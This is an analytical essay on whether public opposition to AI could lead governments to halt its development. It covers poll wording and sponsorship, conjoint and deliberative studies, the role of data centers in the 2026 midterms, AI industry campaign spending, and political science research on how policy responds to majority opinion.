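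People's tendency to agree with survey statements strengthens one earlier finding. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers asked people whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, 49.5% disagreed that it would. The tendency to agree would have made the public seem more hostile to AI than it is, so the true share who disagree may be higher.

### Who pays for the poll

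A group that wants a particular survey result can choose a question that favors it, without falsifying anything. In December 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) asked about a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI. The question gave both parties' arguments, but the Democratic one referred to "unrelated and unpopular provisions", so respondents learned that the plan was unpopular just before giving their opinion of it.

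Groups can also overstate what polls found. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, asserts that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment. That is a much stronger claim than that voters object to the pace of AI development, and the CBS News poll does not support it.

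Two polls by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, give some evidence of how much a sponsor influences results. In 2024 the institute polled Californians on SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reports 65% in favor and 25% against, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. For the second poll, of 1,018 likely voters, the institute worked with an economist who opposed the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports a ratio of 2.5 to 1, so involving an opponent barely changed the result. This is a single case, and it concerned safety testing, which is easier to support than a halt.

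### Choosing between policy packages

Conjoint experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers build policy packages from several features, each set at random, then show people two packages at a time and ask which they prefer. Because of the randomization, if people choose packages with a particular feature more often over thousands of choices, that feature must be making the packages more attractive.

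*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. After reading about AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing and warfare, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in these areas and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

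People's choices depended most on whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation. They chose a proposal about 56% of the time when its aim was safety and 44% of the time when its aim was innovation, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference, though they still chose innovation about 40% of the time.

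The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, where people also preferred government rules to company rules. It was weaker in India, and in China it was not statistically significant. Left-right ideology made little difference. The preference was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these.

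Many people in the study also answered carelessly. In a question about news sources, people were instructed to select only "Radio" and "TikTok", but about 39% of all respondents and 43.5% of the Americans did not. People also chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so a proposal gained almost as much from being listed first as from aiming at safety. The random design cancels out this bias because safety was equally likely to come first or second. AP-NORC handles the same problem in ordinary polls by reversing the order of the answers for half the sample. Preferences were slightly stronger among the 8,631 people who passed the attention check, which suggests that careless answers made real preferences look weaker than they were.

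However, every package was a form of regulation. Respondents could not choose to leave AI alone or to halt it, so the experiment measured which restrictions people prefer but not how much restriction they want.

### Opinion after discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think once they know more about a subject. Researchers survey a sample of people and give them briefing materials with arguments on each side. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and the researchers then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussion, so the researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of outside events.

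In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the percentages, before and after a weekend of discussion, of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
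| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |

Opinion became more favorable in all four countries, though by less than five points in the United States. The share of American participants agreeing that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points.

The participants were probably not as representative as Chang and colleagues say. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans from its opt-in panel, and 393 of them took part. Of these, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew found that only a third of adults used chatbots in 2024. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably like them more than most people do, and weighting by traits such as age and education would not have corrected for that.

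Later deliberative polls have covered other uses of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and health care. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, in a forum run with companies including Meta and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The discussions were about how to use and regulate AI, so they give little idea of what people would think of a halt after a weekend's discussion.

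A cheaper method is to put the briefing in the questionnaire. The Program for Public Consultation's survey described AI's benefits, including new drugs and economic growth, and then people's concerns. The University of Maryland reports that 80% favored prohibiting deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) in political advertisements, compared with 84% in 2024. Support for a specific restriction can evidently stay high and stable among people who have read about AI's benefits.

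### Which findings hold up

The most reliable finding is that people want safety rules. It appears in ordinary polls, in a poll run jointly with an opponent of regulation, and in an experiment where people had to choose between safety and innovation. The finding that people think AI is moving too fast is nearly as reliable. AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov all found majorities with this view, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

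Some polls have found less than a majority, though. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters said in September 2026 that AI was moving too fast. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* cites a Politico poll in which only 44% said AI was developing too quickly. These figures are 14 and 20 points below AP-NORC's, much too large a gap for sampling error to explain, so the samples, questions or answer choices must have made a difference. Far more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly, and that is a safer claim than any particular majority figure.

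The few polls on superintelligence consistently find opposition to it, but most were conducted for groups that want strict rules. A Future of Life Institute survey found 64% opposed to developing AI of human level or above until it is proven safe and controllable, according to PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*. That wording mentions safety but not the downsides of waiting. A majority might still be opposed if the question included them, but these polls can't establish that.

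The figures on support for stopping AI altogether are the least reliable. They change with the wording, the costs mentioned, and whether companies or governments would do the stopping. Premise 2 is therefore probably true of the wish for slower and safer AI, but we have no comparable evidence of a settled majority for a halt. Even a settled view may not matter much to the person who holds it. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 51% supported a pause, but 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

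## Whether opposition to AI decides votes

Premise 3 is that opposition to AI matters enough to people to change their votes. That depends on salience, or how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. A poll on the pace of AI doesn't measure salience.

A large majority can lose to a small minority that cares more. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a race where candidate A wants to restrict AI and candidate B doesn't. 700 voters agree with A, but they rank AI last among their concerns, so they vote on other issues and split evenly between the candidates. The other 300 agree with B. Of these, 100 vote on AI alone and choose B, while the remaining 200 split evenly. B wins by 550 votes to 450, although 70% of voters prefer A's policy. If slightly more than 100 of the 700 also voted on AI alone, and the rest still split evenly, A would win.

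### Where AI ranks among the issues

In September 2026, a new organization launched by Alex Bores commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Bores is a New York state legislator who wrote a law regulating AI and then ran for Congress. AI came last among the 13 issues voters said they cared about, Gold reports, even though Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. Bores would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, so there is little reason to suspect that the poll understates its importance.

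The exit polls in November seem at first to contradict this. NBC News asked voters how much each of five issues had mattered in their vote for Congress. The figures below, from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), are the percentages who called each issue a crucial or major factor.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90 |
| Cost of living | 89 |
| War in Iran | 74 |
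| Immigration enforcement | 73 |
| AI and data centers | 56 |

The 56% consists of 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". Other surveys of voters got similar answers. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). About one in four voters called AI data centers crucial in the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

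Few voters choose AI or data centers when asked to name a single most important issue. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). At the end of that month, 3% of the 1,952 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm TrueDot called data centers the most important issue in their vote, which ranked them 14th of 15. AI came last, at 1%, in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

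NBC's exit poll overstates how much each issue matters because it let people give every issue a high rating. The five percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. A question about the top issue understates concern, because it counts a voter whose second concern is data centers the same as one who never thinks about them.

TrueDot also tested whether the wording of the question affected the answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in the second half, only 33% said data centers had influenced them. Chance could explain only a few points of the 24-point gap. OpenAI paid for the survey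 and has an interest in a low figure, but the gap itself is convincing because TrueDot assigned the wordings at random. It suggests that a good part of the 56% in NBC's exit poll came from people who will say an issue influenced their vote if a pollster brings it up.

### The dispute over the exit polls

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry lobby group, accepted that concern about AI had "increased fast" but pointed out that AI and data centers were the least salient of the five issues in the exit poll. The technology writer Brian Merchant replied that 23% is a very high share to call the issue crucial. In *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), he calls the industry's argument patronizing. He writes that voters know economic inequality, data center construction and billionaires' attempts to buy elections are connected, so someone who votes against high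 prices and corruption may be voting partly against AI. Merchant concedes that most voters were almost certainly not talking about AI on election day.

Kovacevich is right about the ranking, but decent evidence also supports the connection Merchant describes. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, higher electricity bills came first (23%), ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). Lundry, who tracked the local ballot measures on data centers, concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. Reason adds that even 3% naming data centers as their top issue is a big change from 2024, when practically nobody would have.

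But even if Merchant is right about the connection, it does little to help the case for a halt. Someone who votes against data centers because of an electricity bill has no further complaint if the company pays for its own power. The exit poll question also combined "AI and data centers", so the 23% includes people who object to the buildings, the technology, or both. No one knows how many of them would vote to stop the development of more capable models.

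### What AI money bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the election, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The largest was Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It had collected $140 million by October, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead rather than the states.

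Bores was one of its first targets. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him a week before the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million in his favor, and an Anthropic investor had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost, but more AI money backed him than opposed him. The race is therefore a poor example of the industry buying a result, though people often cite it as a warning to politicians who want to regulate AI.

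Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5 million in AI money, lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline" (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). The industry also backed a Democrat who lost, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. Angela Gonzales Torres, who challenged him from the left and won, had attacked him for taking Leading the Future's money.

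Ohio's Senate race was the clearest contest over data centers. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Leading the Future supported Husted. He sponsored a bill to stop companies from passing the cost of grid upgrades for data centers on to households, but the bill failed. In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around his neck. Brown won by about five points.

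The industry's opponents were also well funded, so the election results alone don't show that voters punished the industry's allies. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, as much as Leading the Future had raised.

### Why the results don't isolate AI

The Democrats won nearly everywhere in November 2026, for many reasons. Voters cared most about the economy and preferred the Democrats on that and almost every other issue, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026). Republicans backed by the AI industry would probably have done badly without its support. AI money was also not unusual in failing. Republican-aligned outside groups outspent liberal ones by $360 million and still lost several expensive Senate races, according to International Business Times'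 *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026).

Positions on data centers are also correlated with party, which makes their effects on votes hard to separate. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning, 13 were boosters, but if most Republicans are boosters, most Republican losers will be too, whatever voters think of AI. A fair test would compare boosters and skeptics in the same party who were defending equally close seats.

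However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. In Texas, for example, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Another possibility is that Democrats used the issue mainly in places where they expected to struggle. Because campaigns choose where to advertise, we can't tell from the results what effect the advertisements had.

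Voters' statements about themselves aren't much more reliable. Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for AI accountability, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the election. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who took money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers. A switch by a quarter of voters would have been the largest realignment in decades. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

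Other evidence for an effect has the same weakness. In a Hart Research poll, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). But this doesn't show that the issue won them votes, and Democrats had an advantage on most issues. Four survey researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. That claim is considerably weaker than the headline and about as much as anyone can show. A better test would be a conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, but with candidates whose positions on AI, prices and immigration vary at random.

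Still, an issue can decide a close race by changing a small share of votes. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so data centers would account for Brown's whole five-point win if they moved 2.5% of Ohio's voters from Husted to him. That is plausible in a state where Brown campaigned on them for months, but nearly everyone who cared enough about data centers to vote on the issue may already have been a Democrat.

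So Premise 3 may well be true of data centers in a few close races. Politicians also seem to believe it, which could matter as much as whether it is true. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centers. There is hardly any evidence that opposition to frontier AI itself, rather than to data centers, changed votes.

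### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that organized business tends to win on issues voters aren't following. His main example is the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to executives but decide very few people's votes. Politicians gain nothing by mastering such a subject, so they defer to the executives who know it, and business groups help write the rules. Business loses much of this advantage once voters start following an issue, as they sometimes do with executive pay, because politicians then have to worry about how voters will react.

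On this theory, AI companies should lose fights over data centers, which people can see, and win fights over how to test frontier models, which few people follow. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions determine policy on issues that get little public attention, and that without mass mobilization American policy will favor the technology industry by default. They compare the AI super PACs with the cryptocurrency lobby, which used campaign money with considerable success.

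However, Culpepper's theory works best when business is united. In the Bores race, money connected to OpenAI and money connected to Anthropic was spent on opposing sides of a fight over regulation. If AI companies want different rules, we can't use the theory to predict which of them will win. But neither side was campaigning for a halt, so a decision made through quiet politics seems unlikely to produce one.

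### Whether to make AI a bigger issue

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that people who want strict rules for AI should not try to get them by making voters care about the issue. He thinks that once AI becomes a major political issue, policy will depend on the public mood and not on the merits. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment even when something else caused it, and politicians to fit AI into causes they already support. Bernie Sanders, for instance, who has long opposed corporate power, now opposes AI companies.

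Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking things. A loose coalition, ranging from Nashville musicians to people who fear extinction, defeated attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Its members only had to agree on what they opposed, and they began to disagree about what to do instead. Leicht thinks safety rules for frontier AI must be precise, because a clumsy rule might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He would rather have experts, companies and legislators work out a compromise while few people are paying attention. He admits that the objection that this is undemocratic deeply troubles him, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and that voters can judge the result afterwards.

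Culpepper's theory suggests that a compromise reached in private will suit the companies. Leicht thinks the situation differs from earlier fights with industry, because advocates of regulation now have money and access, and because companies know that an angry public could later force something worse on them. Whether such a compromise works depends on how much the companies fear that threat. They may fear it more after November 2026, but voters and loud campaigns, not quiet negotiation, made it credible.

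Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the case for a mass movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues there that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the law. Researchers who worry about extinction can't match the industry's money, so they need many allies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants them to join forces with people worried about their children or about a data center nearby. The present movement is small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

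Leicht worries that in such an alliance extinction would drop off the agenda, since most of the allies care about other things. This seems plausible to me as a prediction about legislation, and the one message test on the subject supports it.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe) did worst in every demographic group. The paper offers three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have trouble engaging with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives.

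The test measured reactions to messages, but people moved by a message may still not attend a meeting or change their vote. The test also dates from 2025, and fear of extinction may have become easier to mobilize since then.

If the ranking still holds, campaigners for a halt face a choice between talking about extinction, which is the main argument for a halt but moves the fewest people, and talking about jobs and children, which move more people but can be addressed without a halt. Congress could pay for retraining and set age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy many of the people who joined the movement over those issues while companies continued training more capable models.

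## Whether governments do what majorities want

Premise 4 is that governments act on what the majority wants. Political scientists have studied this for decades on issues such as taxes, schools and defense, and they measure it in two ways. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Congruence is whether existing policy matches what the majority wants.

A government can do well on responsiveness and badly on congruence, or the reverse. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, imagines a place where the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10. Citizens then decide they want $11. A perfectly responsive government would raise the wage by a dollar, to $12, which is still a dollar too high. A government that did nothing would match public opinion exactly. A legislature could similarly add a disclosure rule every time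 polls showed more opposition to AI and never come close to the amount of regulation most people want.

The two measures also differ in real votes. Matsusaka collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, which showed what each legislator's district thought of the same law. On congruence, legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% that random voting would produce. On responsiveness, each extra percentage point of support in a district made a yes vote about 1.08 points more likely. But when Matsusaka calculated both measures separately for each law and chamber, high responsiveness did not reliably go with high congruence, so evidence that governments respond to opinion does not show that majorities get what they want.

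### How often policy follows opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) is the best-known early study of whether policy responds to public opinion. Page and Shapiro examined survey questions put to Americans more than once between 1935 and 1979, found 357 significant changes in opinion, and checked what happened to policy. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. The match was closest for large, stable changes in opinion on salient issues. Page and Shapiro thought that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that all of American politics is responsive to the public.

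Opinion on AI meets some of these conditions. Americans' concern about it jumped in 2023 and has stayed high, so the change was large and stable. But AI ranks near the bottom of the issues people vote on.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. States where a policy had more support were considerably more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view (known as congruence) only about half the time. Both can be true. For example, if every state adopted a policy only when at least 65% of its residents supported it, support would predict adoption very well, but the majority would lose in every state where support was between 50% and 65%.

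Later studies of specific policies have also found that policy matches majority opinion about half the time, as Matsusaka (2025) notes in a separate article in *The Journal of Politics*. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* uses newer data to confirm the shortfall in the states, but reports some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was large. According to *Issue representation*, an unsigned research summary, Congress failed to represent the majority in about half of the policy areas it dealt with from 2006 to 2022, mostly by blocking popular policies.

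Overall, government policy matches majority opinion more often than the 50% expected by chance. The rate in surveyed cases is 50% because pollsters mostly ask about controversial policies and leave out the many laws that nearly everyone accepts, such as the ban on burglary. AI regulation is controversial enough for the 50% figure to be relevant.

### The dispute over affluent influence

Governments might also follow some people's opinions more than others'. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each question they estimated support among people at the 50th income percentile (average citizens) and the 90th (the affluent), and recorded which side the major interest groups took. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

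The figures below, which Bashir (2015) reprints, are regression coefficients. A larger number means a stronger association between a group's support and the adoption of a policy.

| Group | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' influence on policy, which seems substantial when they are considered alone, almost vanishes when the same model includes economic elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their finding.

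If they are right, this matters for AI because the affluent seem less worried about it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, well-paid and highly educated professionals preferred safety over innovation less strongly than other people did.

However, average citizens and the affluent mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell which group a government is following. The two groups' support for policies had a correlation of 0.94 before Gilens and Page corrected for survey error and 0.78 afterwards, and they were on the same side of about 90% of the questions.

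Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations but gave average citizens about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the influence of average citizens at essentially zero. In *Simulating representation*, Gilens replied that he had resampled the real data 2,000 times to recalculate the uncertainty of the estimates and had got almost exactly the published figures. That is decent evidence that the estimates are stable, but resampling can't detect a mistake in the model itself.

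Bashir also found that in the 185 cases where the two groups were on opposite sides, average citizens got their way 47% of the time. This looks nothing like oligarchy, though it is a bit less impressive than it sounds. Only a third of all the proposed changes happened, and in these disputes average citizens more often opposed the change. They would therefore have won slightly more than half the time if the government had ignored both groups. With only 185 cases, the difference between that and 47% could easily be luck.

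Enns (2015) raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*: even on issues where the middle class and the affluent differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. This happened because the policies most popular with one group were usually the most popular with the other. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this kind of agreement is not enough, because a person who gets what she wants only when someone richer also wants it has no power of her own and will not get it when they disagree. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that such disagreements had made little practical difference. Gilens's finding that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored came from 5.1% of his data, and equal treatment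 would have changed only about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

Gilens tried to separate the influence of the affluent from that of the poor (the 10th percentile) by examining only the 723 policies on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. The coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. In May 2026, Enns argued in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this result is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

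Enns divided the 723 policies into those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, policies with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the policies that the poor liked more had high support among the poor and a lower chance of adoption overall, so combining the sets flattened the trend. After Enns adjusted for which group liked a policy more, the coefficients were almost equal, at 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

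This adjustment doesn't account for the finding that, at the same level of support, a policy was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. That could be a sign of the influence of the affluent, but Enns considers the evidence on this point inconclusive.

None of this research measures the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The people who fund AI super PACs are much richer, and their influence would appear in these data only through interest groups. Interest groups did influence policy in Gilens and Page's model, and business groups did so partly because there were so many of them. After adjusting for numbers, business groups and mass-membership groups had roughly equal influence. The most defensible reading of the dispute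 is that ordinary people have some influence on policy, and organized groups do too.

### The advantage of existing law

Even very popular changes usually take a long time or fail. In Gilens and Page's data, changes favored by at least 80% of average citizens happened within four years only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favored by at least 80% of the affluent. Political scientists call this tendency to keep existing policy "status quo bias."

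Veto points, the stages at which a single defeat can stop a bill, explain much of why popular bills fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a popular bill has to get past the House, the Senate (where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate) and the president, and has a 70% chance at each stage if it gets that far. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7³, or about 34%.

Government inaction helps whichever side existing law already favors. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the government approves it, so delay keeps the drug off the market. An AI company needs no general permission to train a more capable model, so delay lets the training continue. A law to halt training would have to pass every stage at which it could be blocked, so developers would need to win at only one. If Congress required a license for every large training run, delay would instead help people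 who want a halt, but Congress would first have to pass the licensing law.

The design of a moratorium matters for the same reason. If it has a fixed end date, development resumes unless the legislature votes to extend the ban. Development stays illegal by default if the ban lasts until regulators certify that a safety condition has been met. Status quo bias can also protect existing rules. It has helped states keep their AI laws, because companies that want to override them need Congress to pass a new law.

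AI can also change the world while the law stays the same. A speed limit set in 1990 still limits cars to the same speed, but a law written for chatbots may do little about AI agents that run a company. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for a change in a policy's effect that occurs because circumstances change and the legislature does not update the policy. Drift could move AI further from what its opponents want each year, even if they never lose a vote.

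### Why demand for regulation falls as rules pass

Suppose that the veto points gave way and Congress began to pass the rules people want. One might expect each success to build momentum for the next, ending in a halt. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gives a reason to expect the opposite. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops when the room is warm enough. In Wlezien's model, the public similarly calls for more of a policy until it has as much as it wants. In symbols,

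R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's relative preference, or how much more (or less) it wants. The public's position is that of the median citizen, who has as many people wanting more on one side as wanting less on the other. R rises if people come to want more regulation and falls if the government provides it.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending between 1973 and 1991. Surveys asked people whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and on five social areas, such as health and education. He measured R by subtracting the "too much" percentage from the "too little" percentage. Demand for more spending fell when Congress appropriated more money and rose when it cut spending. Demand for defense spending also depended on how much Americans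 disliked the Soviet Union, which Wlezien used to indicate how much defense they wanted.

Polls on AI regulation mostly measure R. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much, so Wlezien's measure would be 57 points. That shows strong demand for more regulation than the little that exists now, but not how much would be enough.

The following example uses invented numbers. The scale runs from 0, meaning no restrictions on AI, to 100, meaning a halt.

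| Event | Preferred level (P*) | Actual level (P) | Relative preference (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few rules | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Congress requires safety tests | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Congress limits new data centers | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| An AI accident frightens people | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Congress requires training licenses | 65 | 65 | 0 |

At the start, the public wants much more regulation, which a reader of the polls could mistake for support for a halt. But each law reduces the demand, and the median citizen is satisfied once regulation reaches 45. The accident creates new demand, which lasts until regulation reaches 65. If Congress then imposed a halt, R would be −35 and the public would want the restrictions loosened. In this model, the public demands a halt only if P* reaches 100, meaning that the median citizen wants a halt and not just more control. Existing surveys give no good reason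 to think that the median American wants one.

If the model is right, moderate rules hurt campaigns for a halt by satisfying many of the voters those campaigns need. For the same reason, such rules could benefit AI companies. A company that helps block every rule keeps R high, and an accident would then add to demand that was already large.

The model holds only if people notice what the government does. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports Soroka and Wlezien's finding that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of which way national policy is moving, and that the public as a whole responds to it. Coverage may be a worse guide to technical rules. A signing ceremony for a weak AI law could reduce demand for regulation more than a strict testing standard that few reporters understand.

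Public demand for more government action also doesn't always fall to zero. In *The Opinion-Policy Disconnect*, Bartels compared the government spending people wanted with the spending they thought they had in 23 countries. The gaps were large and persistent, and citizens in every country and every year wanted more spent on health, education, pensions, the environment and law enforcement. The public could likewise spend decades wanting more AI regulation than it has, which would be a failure of representation but wouldn't halt AI either.

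The model could also mislead because a single scale for AI policy hides the difference between superintelligence and everything else. Given the polls, the public's preferred level on a separate scale for superintelligence might well be a ban, and rules on data centers would then do nothing to reduce demand for that ban. But Wlezien expects the thermostat to work where policy is clearly defined and salient to the public, and policy on superintelligence is not yet clearly defined or salient.

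The thermostatic model may also not fit AI. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner apply it to issues that divide the parties, and use other models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, where values change in one direction over many years. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, kept growing after states began to legalize it. If rejection of AI became a cultural shift of that kind, new restrictions might not reduce the demand for more. Concern about AI has been flat since 2023, which doesn't look like the early years of such a shift, though the rise among young adults could be the start of one.

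### Public consultations on AI

Governments have also asked people directly what to do about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three public consultations, in which a government invites comments from anyone before settling a policy. In early 2024, the United States asked about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Colombia asked about a draft plan for the ethical adoption of AI, and Australia asked how to make AI safe and responsible.

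Aaronson and Moreno asked five questions about each consultation: how and when the government sought comments, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a cross-section of the public, who responded, and whether it gave evidence of using the comments. Very few people took part. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The American notice had 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would have deterred most people. In Colombia the comment period lasted just over a week, and more than half of the respondents were academics.

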